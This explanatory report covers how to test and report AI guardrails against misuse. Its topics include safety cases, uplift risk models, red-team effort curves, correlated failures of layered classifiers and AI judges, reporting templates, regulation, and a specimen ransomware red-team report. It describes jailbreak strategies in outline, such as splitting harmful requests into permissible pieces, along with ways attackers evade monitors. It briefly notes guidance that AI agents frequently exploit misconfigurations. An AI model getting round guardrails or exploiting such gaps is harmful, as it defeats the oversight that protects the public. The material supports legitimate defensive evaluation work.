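Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that can act. For example, a company might want an agent to process invoices that arrive by email. One model, with no access to tools, reads each email and can return only the word "invoice" or "other". A separate program that never receives the email selects the next step. An attacker who hides instructions in the email can at most change which word the model returns.

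The table gives examples of what a developer could prove about each kind of control, assuming that the software works as designed.

| Control | What a proof can establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of five email recipients | The agent never emails anyone else | It sends a secret to one of the five |
| No permission to use the delete command | The agent never runs that command | It overwrites a file with blank text |
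| A reader limited to "invoice" or "other" | Nothing else from the email reaches the program that acts | The reader chooses the wrong word |

These controls still need testing, but testers check whether the conditions of the proof hold in the real system rather than sampling from an endless variety of prompts. They can attempt each forbidden action directly, look for routes that avoid the monitor, and compare the live service's settings with those in the design.

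Testers should expect to find mistakes in the settings. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST and two US security agencies published guidance in October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. They recommend giving agents as little access as possible and sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allow-list. They also tell developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

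These methods help little when the harmful output is the text itself. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the damage is done when the user reads the answer, and a monitor has no later action to stop. The developer can prove that only people on an approved list have access to the chatbot, but has to rely on testing to judge whether it will refuse to answer a dangerous question.

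## From test results to a claim about risk

Suppose a developer has good evidence that attackers get past a guardrail in no more than 5% of attempts. The developer still doesn't know how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how many people try, how long they persist, how much the model's answers help them and how much damage they do if they succeed. A 5% failure rate may add almost no risk if the answers are in any university library, but it may be far too high if they supply the one step that most would-be attackers can't manage.

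Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call the missing quantity harmful capability uplift, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what conventional tools provide. They argue that researchers should measure it by studying people who use the models, instead of relying so heavily on benchmarks and red-teaming.

A safety case is one way to get from test results to a claim about harm. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The developer starts with a broad claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can see which part to dispute.

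### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole argument for a hypothetical developer whose assistant would be dangerous without guardrails. The developer therefore has to show that the guardrails reduce the risk enough. These guardrails include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a jailbreak bounty and daily retraining against new jailbreaks.

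The top claim is that the assistant does not increase the expected harm from some class of misuse above a threshold, which the developer might set in deaths or dollars per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- The guardrails, together with the developer's promises to respond to new attacks, keep the risk from that pathway below the threshold.
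- The developer will keep the guardrails in place.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The detailed testing therefore does not estimate the risk from well-funded experts. The developer has to rule out that risk under the first claim, using expert judgement and tests of what the model can do.

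Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests to test the guardrails. The set covers every stage of the pathway, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The specialists keep the requests secret from the staff who build the guardrails. If a request is too dangerous to show even to the red team, the developer can substitute a safer one but has to justify doing so.

Each member of the red team then tries to get useful answers, in any order and by any method. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. The developer plots an effort curve for each person, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the guardrails.

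The developer accounts for bans separately so that the red team can keep working. In the main test, it tells members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their totals. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

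What Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model converts the delay into expected harm. The annual risk is:

*a* × *D* × the average of *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* will succeed. The average is over how long different people persist. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

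Guardrails lower the risk by changing *p*(*t*). Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the guardrails for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

Attackers reach the same chance of success, but later, and some will have given up by then. The published equation for risk without the assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which is a misprint.

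### The calculation with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20 novices a year attempt a kind of cyberattack that causes $10 million of damage when it works. The developer will accept up to $3 million of added damage a year. Each day of work with the unguarded assistant adds 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, while a day of work without any assistant adds 0.02 points. An attacker with the unguarded assistant makes one request a day.

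In the main test, red-teamers take 15 days to find a working jailbreak and then spend one extra day on each of ten requests. They would have lost five accounts during the search, and replacing an account takes a day in the ban test. The adjusted effort curve therefore starts with a 20-day delay and adds a day for each request. An attacker who gives up after 40 days has 20 days left after that delay. Each request takes two days instead of one, so those 20 days produce as much progress as ten days with the unguarded assistant.

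| Attacker gives up after | Attempts per year | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 12 | 0.8% | 4% | 1% |
| 100 days | 6 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| 200 days | 2 | 4% | 20% | 9% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.296** | **1.48** | **0.54** |

The unguarded assistant would add 1.184 successful attacks a year, or $11.8 million of damage. The guarded one would add 0.244, or about $2.4 million, which meets the requirement. The guardrails prevent about four-fifths of the added damage by delaying attackers, even though every attacker in the example eventually gets past them. A report that gave only the share of attackers who found a jailbreak would show a 100% failure rate.

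### The signal after release

The estimate needs updating after release because new jailbreaks will appear once many more people use the assistant. In the example safety case, the red team keeps working after release and looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. The developer feeds the results into the same model. If the model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the guardrails or restrict access.

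Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, but they describe a way to check it. They simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the guardrails useless. With their example inputs, the annualised risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A month would be far too long if someone could cause the harm within days of getting the jailbreak, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

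According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but if an attack exposes a fundamental weakness, the fix may take weeks or months. A developer that promises to respond within a month must therefore be willing to withdraw a product while engineers work on the repair.

### The weakest inputs

Small changes to the invented inputs can reverse the conclusion. Each of these changes alone pushes the added damage above the $3 million limit.

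| Change to the illustration | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 million |
| Real attackers evade the guardrails twice as fast as the red team | $5.6 million |
| 40 people try each year instead of 20 | $4.9 million |
| Two of the 40-day attackers persist for 200 days | $3.4 million |
| Attackers face no further delay after 30 days of evasion | $5.8 million |

To avoid underestimating real attackers, Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more skilled than novices and have at least the same resources, including money to buy jailbreaks. The red-teamers should earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer. This makes it likely that the average red-teamer is better than the average novice. But the uplift model treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't account for one unusually good attacker publishing a method that everyone else can use. The developer has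 to catch such methods through continued testing.

In Anthropic's public test of its classifiers, the four people who got through all eight chemical-weapons questions needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The last question alone took each of them at least three hours, which supports the idea that each new request takes time. The 50-hour average leaves out everyone who never finished, so a typical participant would probably have needed longer. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers in its product were smaller and had a lower target for false positives than the ones in the test, so they might be easier to beat.

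Estimates of how many people try, and how often they would succeed, rest mostly on judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. These estimates are a useful record of expert opinion, but there is no long history of such epidemics to check them against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, but finds the evidence on biology too thin to support a number.

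It is also hard to establish how much an unguarded model helps. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time one finishes.

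More data exists on cyberattacks, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine risk models, advises against using their exact numbers for decisions. Its results suggest that AI can increase the number of attackers and attempts, as well as the chance of success and the damage. The simpler uplift model from Clymer and colleagues leaves out any increase in attempts because it uses the same number with and without the assistant.

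Suppose the assistant in the illustration leads four more people to try, with the same mix of persistence as the first 20. The added damage is then $3.5 million. A developer who enters 24 attempts into the formula gets only $2.9 million, because the formula assumes that all 24 would have tried anyway. That mistake puts the result below the threshold when the correct figure is above it.

The developer must also judge how much delay discourages people, and does so mainly by surveying experts. The uplift model counts only the time lost, although some attackers may persist for ideological reasons and others may stop at the first warning because they fear arrest.

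This example relies heavily on extrapolation. The red team's adjusted curve ends after 30 days of evasion, which is how long the least persistent attackers spend on it. The others, who account for 90% of the added damage, spend 60 and 110 days, and nobody has measured how much the guardrails would delay them. Clymer and colleagues recommend letting the red team continue for months after release, so that measurements gradually replace the guesses.

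The choice of comparison can matter as much as any of these numbers. The example safety case compares the risk after the assistant's release with the risk if the developer had not released it. Competitors' models may still be available in the second case, and Timm and colleagues warn that attackers blocked by one model can look for another. If a competitor's model would help them anyway, each developer's added risk may look small while the total risk is large. Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2023.

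Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model and admit that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none and that developers can choose cautious inputs. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. If evading the guardrails clearly takes more time than the assistant would save, experts may not need the calculation. For results close to the threshold, the report should show how far each input could change before the claim fails.

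A developer can make the red team's task easier by telling members the correct answers in advance, or more realistic by penalising wrong answers, since a real attacker who followed bad instructions would lose time. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions that a developer could instead argue that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous even without guardrails, or that society can withstand the misuse. For instance, using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure would lower the chance that an attack succeeds, even if the attacker had a perfect jailbreak.

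### Combining several guardrails

When a safety case relies on several guardrails, multiplying their overall miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if their failures are independent. For two guardrails, the combined rate is the first's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the attacks the first let through. If each misses 10% of attacks overall, but the second misses 60% of those that pass the first, the combined rate is 6%, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

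Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the same relationship using the correlation *ρ* between the two sets of failures:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

When both miss rates are 10%, the total is 1% plus 9% times the correlation *ρ*. A *ρ* of about 0.56 gives the 6% in the example.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often real guardrails fail together. The test included 560 AI agent actions that the guardrails were supposed to block. One guardrail was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were AI models acting as judges.

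| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second AI judge missed about half of what the first one missed. Using judges from different companies helped little, whereas the fixed rules made quite different mistakes from the judges. But the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked on a set of mostly cloud-computing cases they were not designed for.

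A guardrail's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule set's misses by 20%, but caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges. Miss rates also depended on scoring. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions if referring a case to a person counted as catching it, but 9.8% if it did not. The lower figure is justified only if someone actually reviews the referrals.

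None of Yang's tests involved an attacker who adapted to the guardrails. Someone who knew the fixed rules could write an action that matched none of them, so the favourable result for mixed pairs may not hold against such an attacker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on two small, fairly old open-weight models. On one of them, they attacked six guardrails separately and predicted that the combination would fail on 47% of harmful requests, the share that had got past all six. When they attacked the combined system, it failed on 57%. The best single guardrail failed on 65%, so adding the other five helped, but less than the separate tests suggested.

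Combining the guardrails also blocked more harmless prompts than expected. With a seventh guardrail added, the expected refusal rate on a set of these prompts, calculated from the separate results, was 60%, but the system refused 83%. Some guardrails change the prompt or the model's instructions, which can trigger refusals that no component would cause alone.

The seventh guardrail, a separate AI model that checks prompts and answers, seemed by far the strongest against an automated search that recombined stock sentences, letting through only 3% of attacks. When another AI model rewrote the requests, 19% got through, even though this attacker made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who had run only the first attack would have relied too heavily on this guardrail.

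Testers can attack guardrails separately and together, and they can also send the same prompts to each guardrail to see how much their failures overlap. They should send those prompts to the unguarded model too, to see which attacks would fail without any guardrail. On the second model, one guardrail blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but prevented almost no harm, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. To measure what one guardrail adds to the complete system, testers can remove it and repeat the attack.

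The example safety case adds time for a ban only when a red-teamer's behaviour would have triggered one, rather than accounting for bans by simple multiplication. If the classifiers miss a jailbreak and no ban follows, the effort curve includes no extra time from bans.

### Safety cases in practice

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report makes a similar argument without calculating expected harm. The company writes that the risk of AI-assisted weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It aimed instead to find the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. This avoids false precision but leaves readers unsure what test result would have shown that the obstacles were too small. A developer could take a qualitative approach and still state in advance how many hours of skilled work a jailbreak must take.

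In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering threats such as chemical and biological weapons. For each, it describes the threat, the models' capabilities and the company's mitigations. Outsiders still have trouble checking the arguments in such reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

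Specialists from older safety-critical industries have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that many are written after development to justify the system, whereas engineers in other fields use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The example by Clymer and colleagues partly addresses this criticism because its safety case continues after release, but it starts with a finished assistant that is already dangerous.

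*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns the danger that a model might secretly pursue its own aims, but some of its criticisms also apply to guardrails. The reviewers found that the evaluations only weakly confirmed the safety case's claims, and that the case lacked assurance about the organisation and its processes. In the example safety case for guardrails, the only evidence that the developer will respond within a month is its policy of doing so. Records of drills or past repairs would be more convincing.

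The claim that guardrails will stay in place can easily fail, as Anthropic discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later used a model to search the affected conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

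The gap probably caused little harm, but more thorough testing of the classifiers would not have revealed it, because the classifiers were not running. To support the claim that guardrails will stay in place, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove the guardrails, but neither rules out an accident. Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about. Developers can look for such gaps by regularly sending known forbidden requests through every route into the service, including those for staff and contractors, and checking that the classifiers respond.

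## Writing the report and choosing a format

A verification report has to let someone who took no part in the testing judge whether the evidence supports the claim. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which outlines a project to make biological evaluations comparable, distinguishes what testers evaluate from what their findings can establish. Testers may evaluate a model on its own, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or the extent to which access to AI changes what people can do. A test of a model's own refusals, for instance, can't establish how well the classifiers around it work, however many prompts the testers used.

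Four proposed formats help keep the two separate. None covers everything a guardrail report needs, but a developer can combine them.

| Format | Written for | What the developer reports | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's template | Safeguards against misuse | Requirements, safeguards, evidence, plan for reassessment, reasons for judging these sufficient | The order of the whole report |
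| Kaur's fields | Tests that found no failures | Trial unit, exact counts, upper limits, positive control, claim | The results of each clean test |
| GovAI's recommendations | Safeguards against biological misuse | Benchmark results, false positives, ease of bypass, each deployment configuration | Deciding how many sets of results to give |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological capability tests | Test items, scoring, model version, uncertainty, interpretation | Describing the test and how people read it |

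The Minimal Standard from Timm and colleagues is a pass mark, so a developer can cite it among the requirements but still needs a format for the report.

### The template and the fields for a clean result

The AI Security Institute turned its five steps into a list of concrete questions for developers. A report that follows the steps in order starts with the requirement and the attackers it covers, so readers know what counts as passing before they see any results. It also separates the evidence from the decision, so a reader can accept the test results and still disagree that they justify a release.

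Kaur's template covers one part of such a report in detail. It has 22 fields, which the developer completes for each category of harm. The first few identify the harm, the testing procedure and the trial unit. The developer then gives the exact number of trials and failures and the number of answers collected per prompt. Next, the developer estimates how strongly results from similar prompts agree and calculates upper limits with and without an adjustment for this agreement. Other fields cover the smallest difference the test could detect, the success rate against a positive control, and the strongest claim the design supports.

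The remaining fields concern whether the result applies outside the test. The developer reports how closely the prompts resemble each kind of real use, whether the guardrail's decisions survive rewording, and how it handles families of attack that nobody used to develop it. In the last field, the developer states whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out. If so, Kaur wants the developer to say that a clean result isn't enough to certify the guardrail and to name the other evidence it relies on.

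Kaur writes that filling in the template mostly requires reporting, not new measurement. That is true of the counts and several fields calculated from them. But a positive control may take hundreds of hours of extra attacks, and comparing test prompts with real attack traffic requires data that few developers have in a usable form. A team with little time should at least report the trial unit, the exact counts and the number of answers per prompt, since it already has all three. The template has no fields for false positives or for who did the testing, so the developer needs to add them.

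### Reporting each deployment configuration

Kaur's template is for one model at a time, but GovAI recommends judging safeguards for each major deployment configuration. With three categories of harm and four configurations, for example, a developer needs 12 sets of results. The developer can reuse a result when two configurations share the relevant guardrail, but has to say so and explain why the differences between the configurations don't matter.

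*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, shows that a report can easily credit the wrong guardrail. Two systems built on an Opus model appeared to block hazardous tasks selectively. When the researchers separated the effects of each layer, the model provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 percentage points, while the two controls added on top contributed 0 and −4.3. A company that had built those controls could have reported the provider's blocking as their effect. The researchers conclude that testers should evaluate the whole route by which a user reaches the model, rather than a named control.

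The same study shows why a report needs to give the false positive rate separately. Both systems blocked hazardous tasks more often than matched harmless ones, but the upper confidence limits for the share of harmless tasks blocked were 51.8% and 40.9%, above the 20% maximum the researchers had set.

GovAI's other recommendations follow a similar logic. In the first two, GovAI asks developers to use shared benchmarks, give results for each category of biological risk along with false positive rates, and report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. The last point matters because a jailbreak that makes the model's answers much worse is less dangerous than one that leaves them intact. GovAI also asks developers to specify how safeguards become stricter as a model gives more help with biology, and how new findings lead to a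 reassessment. The final two recommendations cover trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes the model's own restrictions.

Shared benchmarks have started to appear. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that measures both refusals of dangerous biology requests and answers to harmless ones. GovAI acknowledges that most current evaluations still focus on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all three into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A single level would be convenient for officials, but a strong classifier could raise it enough to hide a weak identity check, so the report would still need the separate results.

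### What carries over from STREAM

STREAM began as a checklist of what developers should publish about a different kind of test, benchmarks that measure whether a model knows enough chemistry or biology to be dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The checklist has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

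Most of the criteria work equally well for guardrails. The developer gives the number of test items and an example, explains how it scored answers and whether people checked any automated grader, and reports the uncertainty in each result. It also names the exact model version and lists the safeguards that were active. The criteria on interpretation are especially useful because guardrail reports could easily omit this information. They ask the developer to state what finding would prove the conclusion wrong, whether it registered that condition in advance, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

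Two of STREAM's criteria need adapting for guardrails. A capability report compares the model with human experts, but the useful comparisons for a guardrail are the same model without it and a positive control. A capability report also describes "elicitation", the work testers did to get the model's best performance. The equivalent in a guardrail test is the attack, so the developer has to add how many attackers there were, their skill, hours, budget and knowledge, and how many attempts they were allowed. STREAM has no criteria for these details because its first version covers only benchmarks. It also has no criteria for false positives.

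McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could meet every criterion while describing a weak attack, though readers would at least be able to tell that it was weak.

### How published documents measure up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the tests, all three settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

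| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had partly or fully met the requirement, so the developers could have improved considerably by copying one another. No company had even partly met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what would falsify the conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores don't show that anyone ignored it. The researchers had helped write the standard they were applying, although others can check their reasons for each judgement.

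One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with one correct choice each, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's designers later used their recommended format, which requires a model to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The first result suggested no progress in a dangerous skill, probably because the easier format could no longer distinguish the models. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the comparison. A guardrail report can mislead in the same way if a new version of the guardrail is tested on attacks that the old one already blocked.

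Kaur checked nine public documents from AI developers, including the Claude 2 card described earlier, for the figures needed to interpret a harm rate. Only one result came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and none came with information about how similar prompts affected one another. She calls the review preliminary. Without a denominator, a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the harm rate. Finding no harmful outputs gives an upper limit of 26% after ten independent prompts and 0.03% after 10,000.

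Some documents have described the guardrails only vaguely. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post comparing four companies, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of their biological safeguards and decent evidence that these were robust. Google DeepMind's report had almost no information about its safeguards and didn't even specify that the company used classifiers to block harmful answers. xAI stated that it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were. Without a clear description of these two companies' safeguards, readers could not begin to judge whether testers had used enough prompts.

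### What official texts require

The European Union has the most detailed official format. Its voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. One chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the potential to cause large-scale harm. Developers that sign this chapter commit to sending the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting such a model on the market.

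That report has to describe every safety mitigation, its limitations, and how it meets the Code's standard, which includes being sufficiently robust against jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The developer must also compare the risk with and without its mitigations, justify accepting what remains, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply the results, the scoring method and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show an official what the test looked like, but too few to check the scoring. If a grader had misjudged 10% of the answers, a random sample of five would include none of the misjudged answers 59% of the time.

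According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties underlying the code took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

The AI Act also requires technical documentation. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. Separate documentation duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A company building a hiring tool therefore has longer to prepare than the developer of the model inside it.

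California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether mitigations are adequate and how they use third parties to assess those mitigations. The law doesn't specify which guardrail tests to run or what failure rate is acceptable. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so exaggerating a conclusion about that risk could violate it.

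American federal guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft, comes closer than the laws do to describing a red-team report. For each exercise, it recommends recording the risk under study, the goal, the team's composition and expertise, and its resources, access and time. It also recommends that the developer summarise the results and include the red team's view of what they mean. The red team's view is valuable because testers who ran out of time while making progress would interpret a clean result differently from testers who ran out of ideas. NIST also recommends listing the safeguards, summarising the evidence that they work, and recording the misuse risk of each deployment.

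NIST has started work on a broader testing standard. Its *Outline* for a "zero draft", a text written before a standard is formally drafted, covers AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The *Outline* leaves specific methods to an appendix, partly because some are still immature, and a developer can't yet use it as a checklist for guardrails.

Since the summer of 2026, US policy has relied on private commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a June order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing its rules for such models. Outsiders therefore can't check a report against those rules.

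On 29 September, six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which plainly includes guardrails. At a meeting in early December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

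The accord is not legally binding, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. One auditor might commission new attacks while another checks only that the company followed its own procedures, and both could truthfully report that they had audited the guardrails. Unless the companies agree on a common method, readers will have to compare what each auditor did before comparing conclusions.

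### A specimen report

The example below covers the fictional Assistant 3.2 and the ransomware requirement set out earlier, which is met if none of 60 independent campaigns succeeds.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Assistant 3.2 with classifier version 14, general users, API |
| Requirements | Working ransomware in at most 5% of campaigns; at most 2% of debugging, patching and log-analysis requests blocked |
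| Plan | Lodged with an outside laboratory on 12 October 2026; no later changes |
| Attackers | 60 security professionals working alone, five from each of 12 firms |
| Resources | One paid account, $2,000 and 40 hours each; any published jailbreak; a description of the classifier |
| Assumptions | No inside help; nobody has stolen the model |
| Protections switched off | Account bans |
| Trial unit | One person's whole campaign |
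| Scoring | Success if code from the assistant encrypts the files on a test machine |
| Result | 0 of 60 campaigns succeeded; 7 produced ransomware code that did not run |
| Positive control | 16 of 20 campaigns by other professionals succeeded against classifier version 9, whose weakness they did not know |
| 95% upper limit | 4.9% if campaigns are independent; 5.9% if colleagues' results have a correlation of 0.1 |
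| False positives | 41 of 3,000 legitimate requests blocked (1.4%; upper limit 1.8%) |
| Classifier outage | System blocked all 400 test requests, as intended |
| Not tested | Teams, longer campaigns, other harms, the consumer app, jailbreaks published after 27 November |
| Withheld | Prompts from the seven near misses; the outside laboratory has read them |

The strongest claim that this evidence supports is:

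> Between 2 and 27 November 2026, none of 60 security professionals obtained working ransomware from Assistant 3.2 with classifier version 14 through the API. Allowing for some similarity between colleagues, we can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of similar attackers would succeed working alone with 40 hours and $2,000. We make no claim about teams, longer attacks or other harms.

The developer required a rate of 5% but can claim only 6%. The pass mark was based on 60 independent campaigns, but five people from one firm probably share training and favourite techniques. If they do, the test included fewer different attackers than it seemed to. The 5.9% comes from the type of statistical model Kaur recommends, which lets the success rate vary from firm to firm. Putting an effective sample size of 43 into the ordinary formula, a shortcut she warns against, would have given 6.7%.

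The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. A reader who thinks colleagues work quite independently can use the 4.9% figure and conclude that the guardrail passed, while a reader who disagrees can reasonably say that the developer never ran the test it had planned. Fifteen more clean campaigns, by five people from each of three new firms, would have resolved this disagreement by lowering the adjusted limit to 4.7%. Hiring one person from each of 60 firms at the start would have been better still.

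The positive control makes the clean result more credible. With 16 successes in 20, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that such testers break version 9 at least 60% of the time. Testers like these would therefore almost certainly have found a weakness in version 14 if it were about as hard to find, but the control provides much less assurance about a subtler one.

A developer deciding whether to release the assistant should also worry about the seven near misses. They didn't count as successes because the code didn't run, but an attacker with more time might fix it. If the report had left them out, its headline result would still have been true, but readers would have had no reason to ask about them. If any campaign had succeeded, the report would also have needed to rate how serious the bypass was on a stated scale.

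### Reading a system card against the same fields

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports several tests that answer different questions. Two of the tests described earlier fit the specimen's fields like this:

| Field | Single harmful requests | Trajectory Labs' attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers evaluated | The model without its production classifiers | Fable 5.1's guardrails |
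| Configuration | API and claude.ai, reported separately | Fable 5.1 |
| Attacker | Nobody adapting; requests in seven languages | An outside contractor whose testers split attacks into permissible requests |
| Trial unit | One request | One session |
| Result | 94.67% harmless on the API, 99.53% on claude.ai | 11 possible breaks, four of which ended in a working exploit |
| Who judged the result | Check the scoring method | Anthropic, after reviewing the transcripts |

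The single-request test handles configuration well because Anthropic reported separate results for the API and claude.ai, as GovAI recommends. But the test covered only part of customers' protection, so it probably understates how well the complete system handles the same requests. Because nobody adapted the requests, neither percentage estimates how often a determined attacker would succeed.

To calculate a margin of error for the percentages, the reader needs to know how many requests were tested and how many were translations of one another. If each request appeared in all seven languages and the results for its translations had a correlation of 0.5, the test would provide only a quarter as much information as the same number of unrelated requests.

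The contractor's attack is more realistic, but its 11 possible breaks can't be converted to a rate without the total number of sessions. Eleven would be alarming in 20 sessions but low in 20,000. The result also depended more on what counted as a break than on the arithmetic. Anthropic explains why it discounted the possible breaks in enough detail for a reader to disagree, which is more useful than just stating that the attack found no failures. But the company was judging its own product, so an outside expert's view of the four sessions that produced an exploit would be more credible.

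The card also covers the automated attack test, which Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1 and three earlier models. If the attack often succeeds against one of the earlier models, that model can serve as a positive control. A clean or nearly clean result for Fable 5.1 would then be unlikely to come from a broken test.

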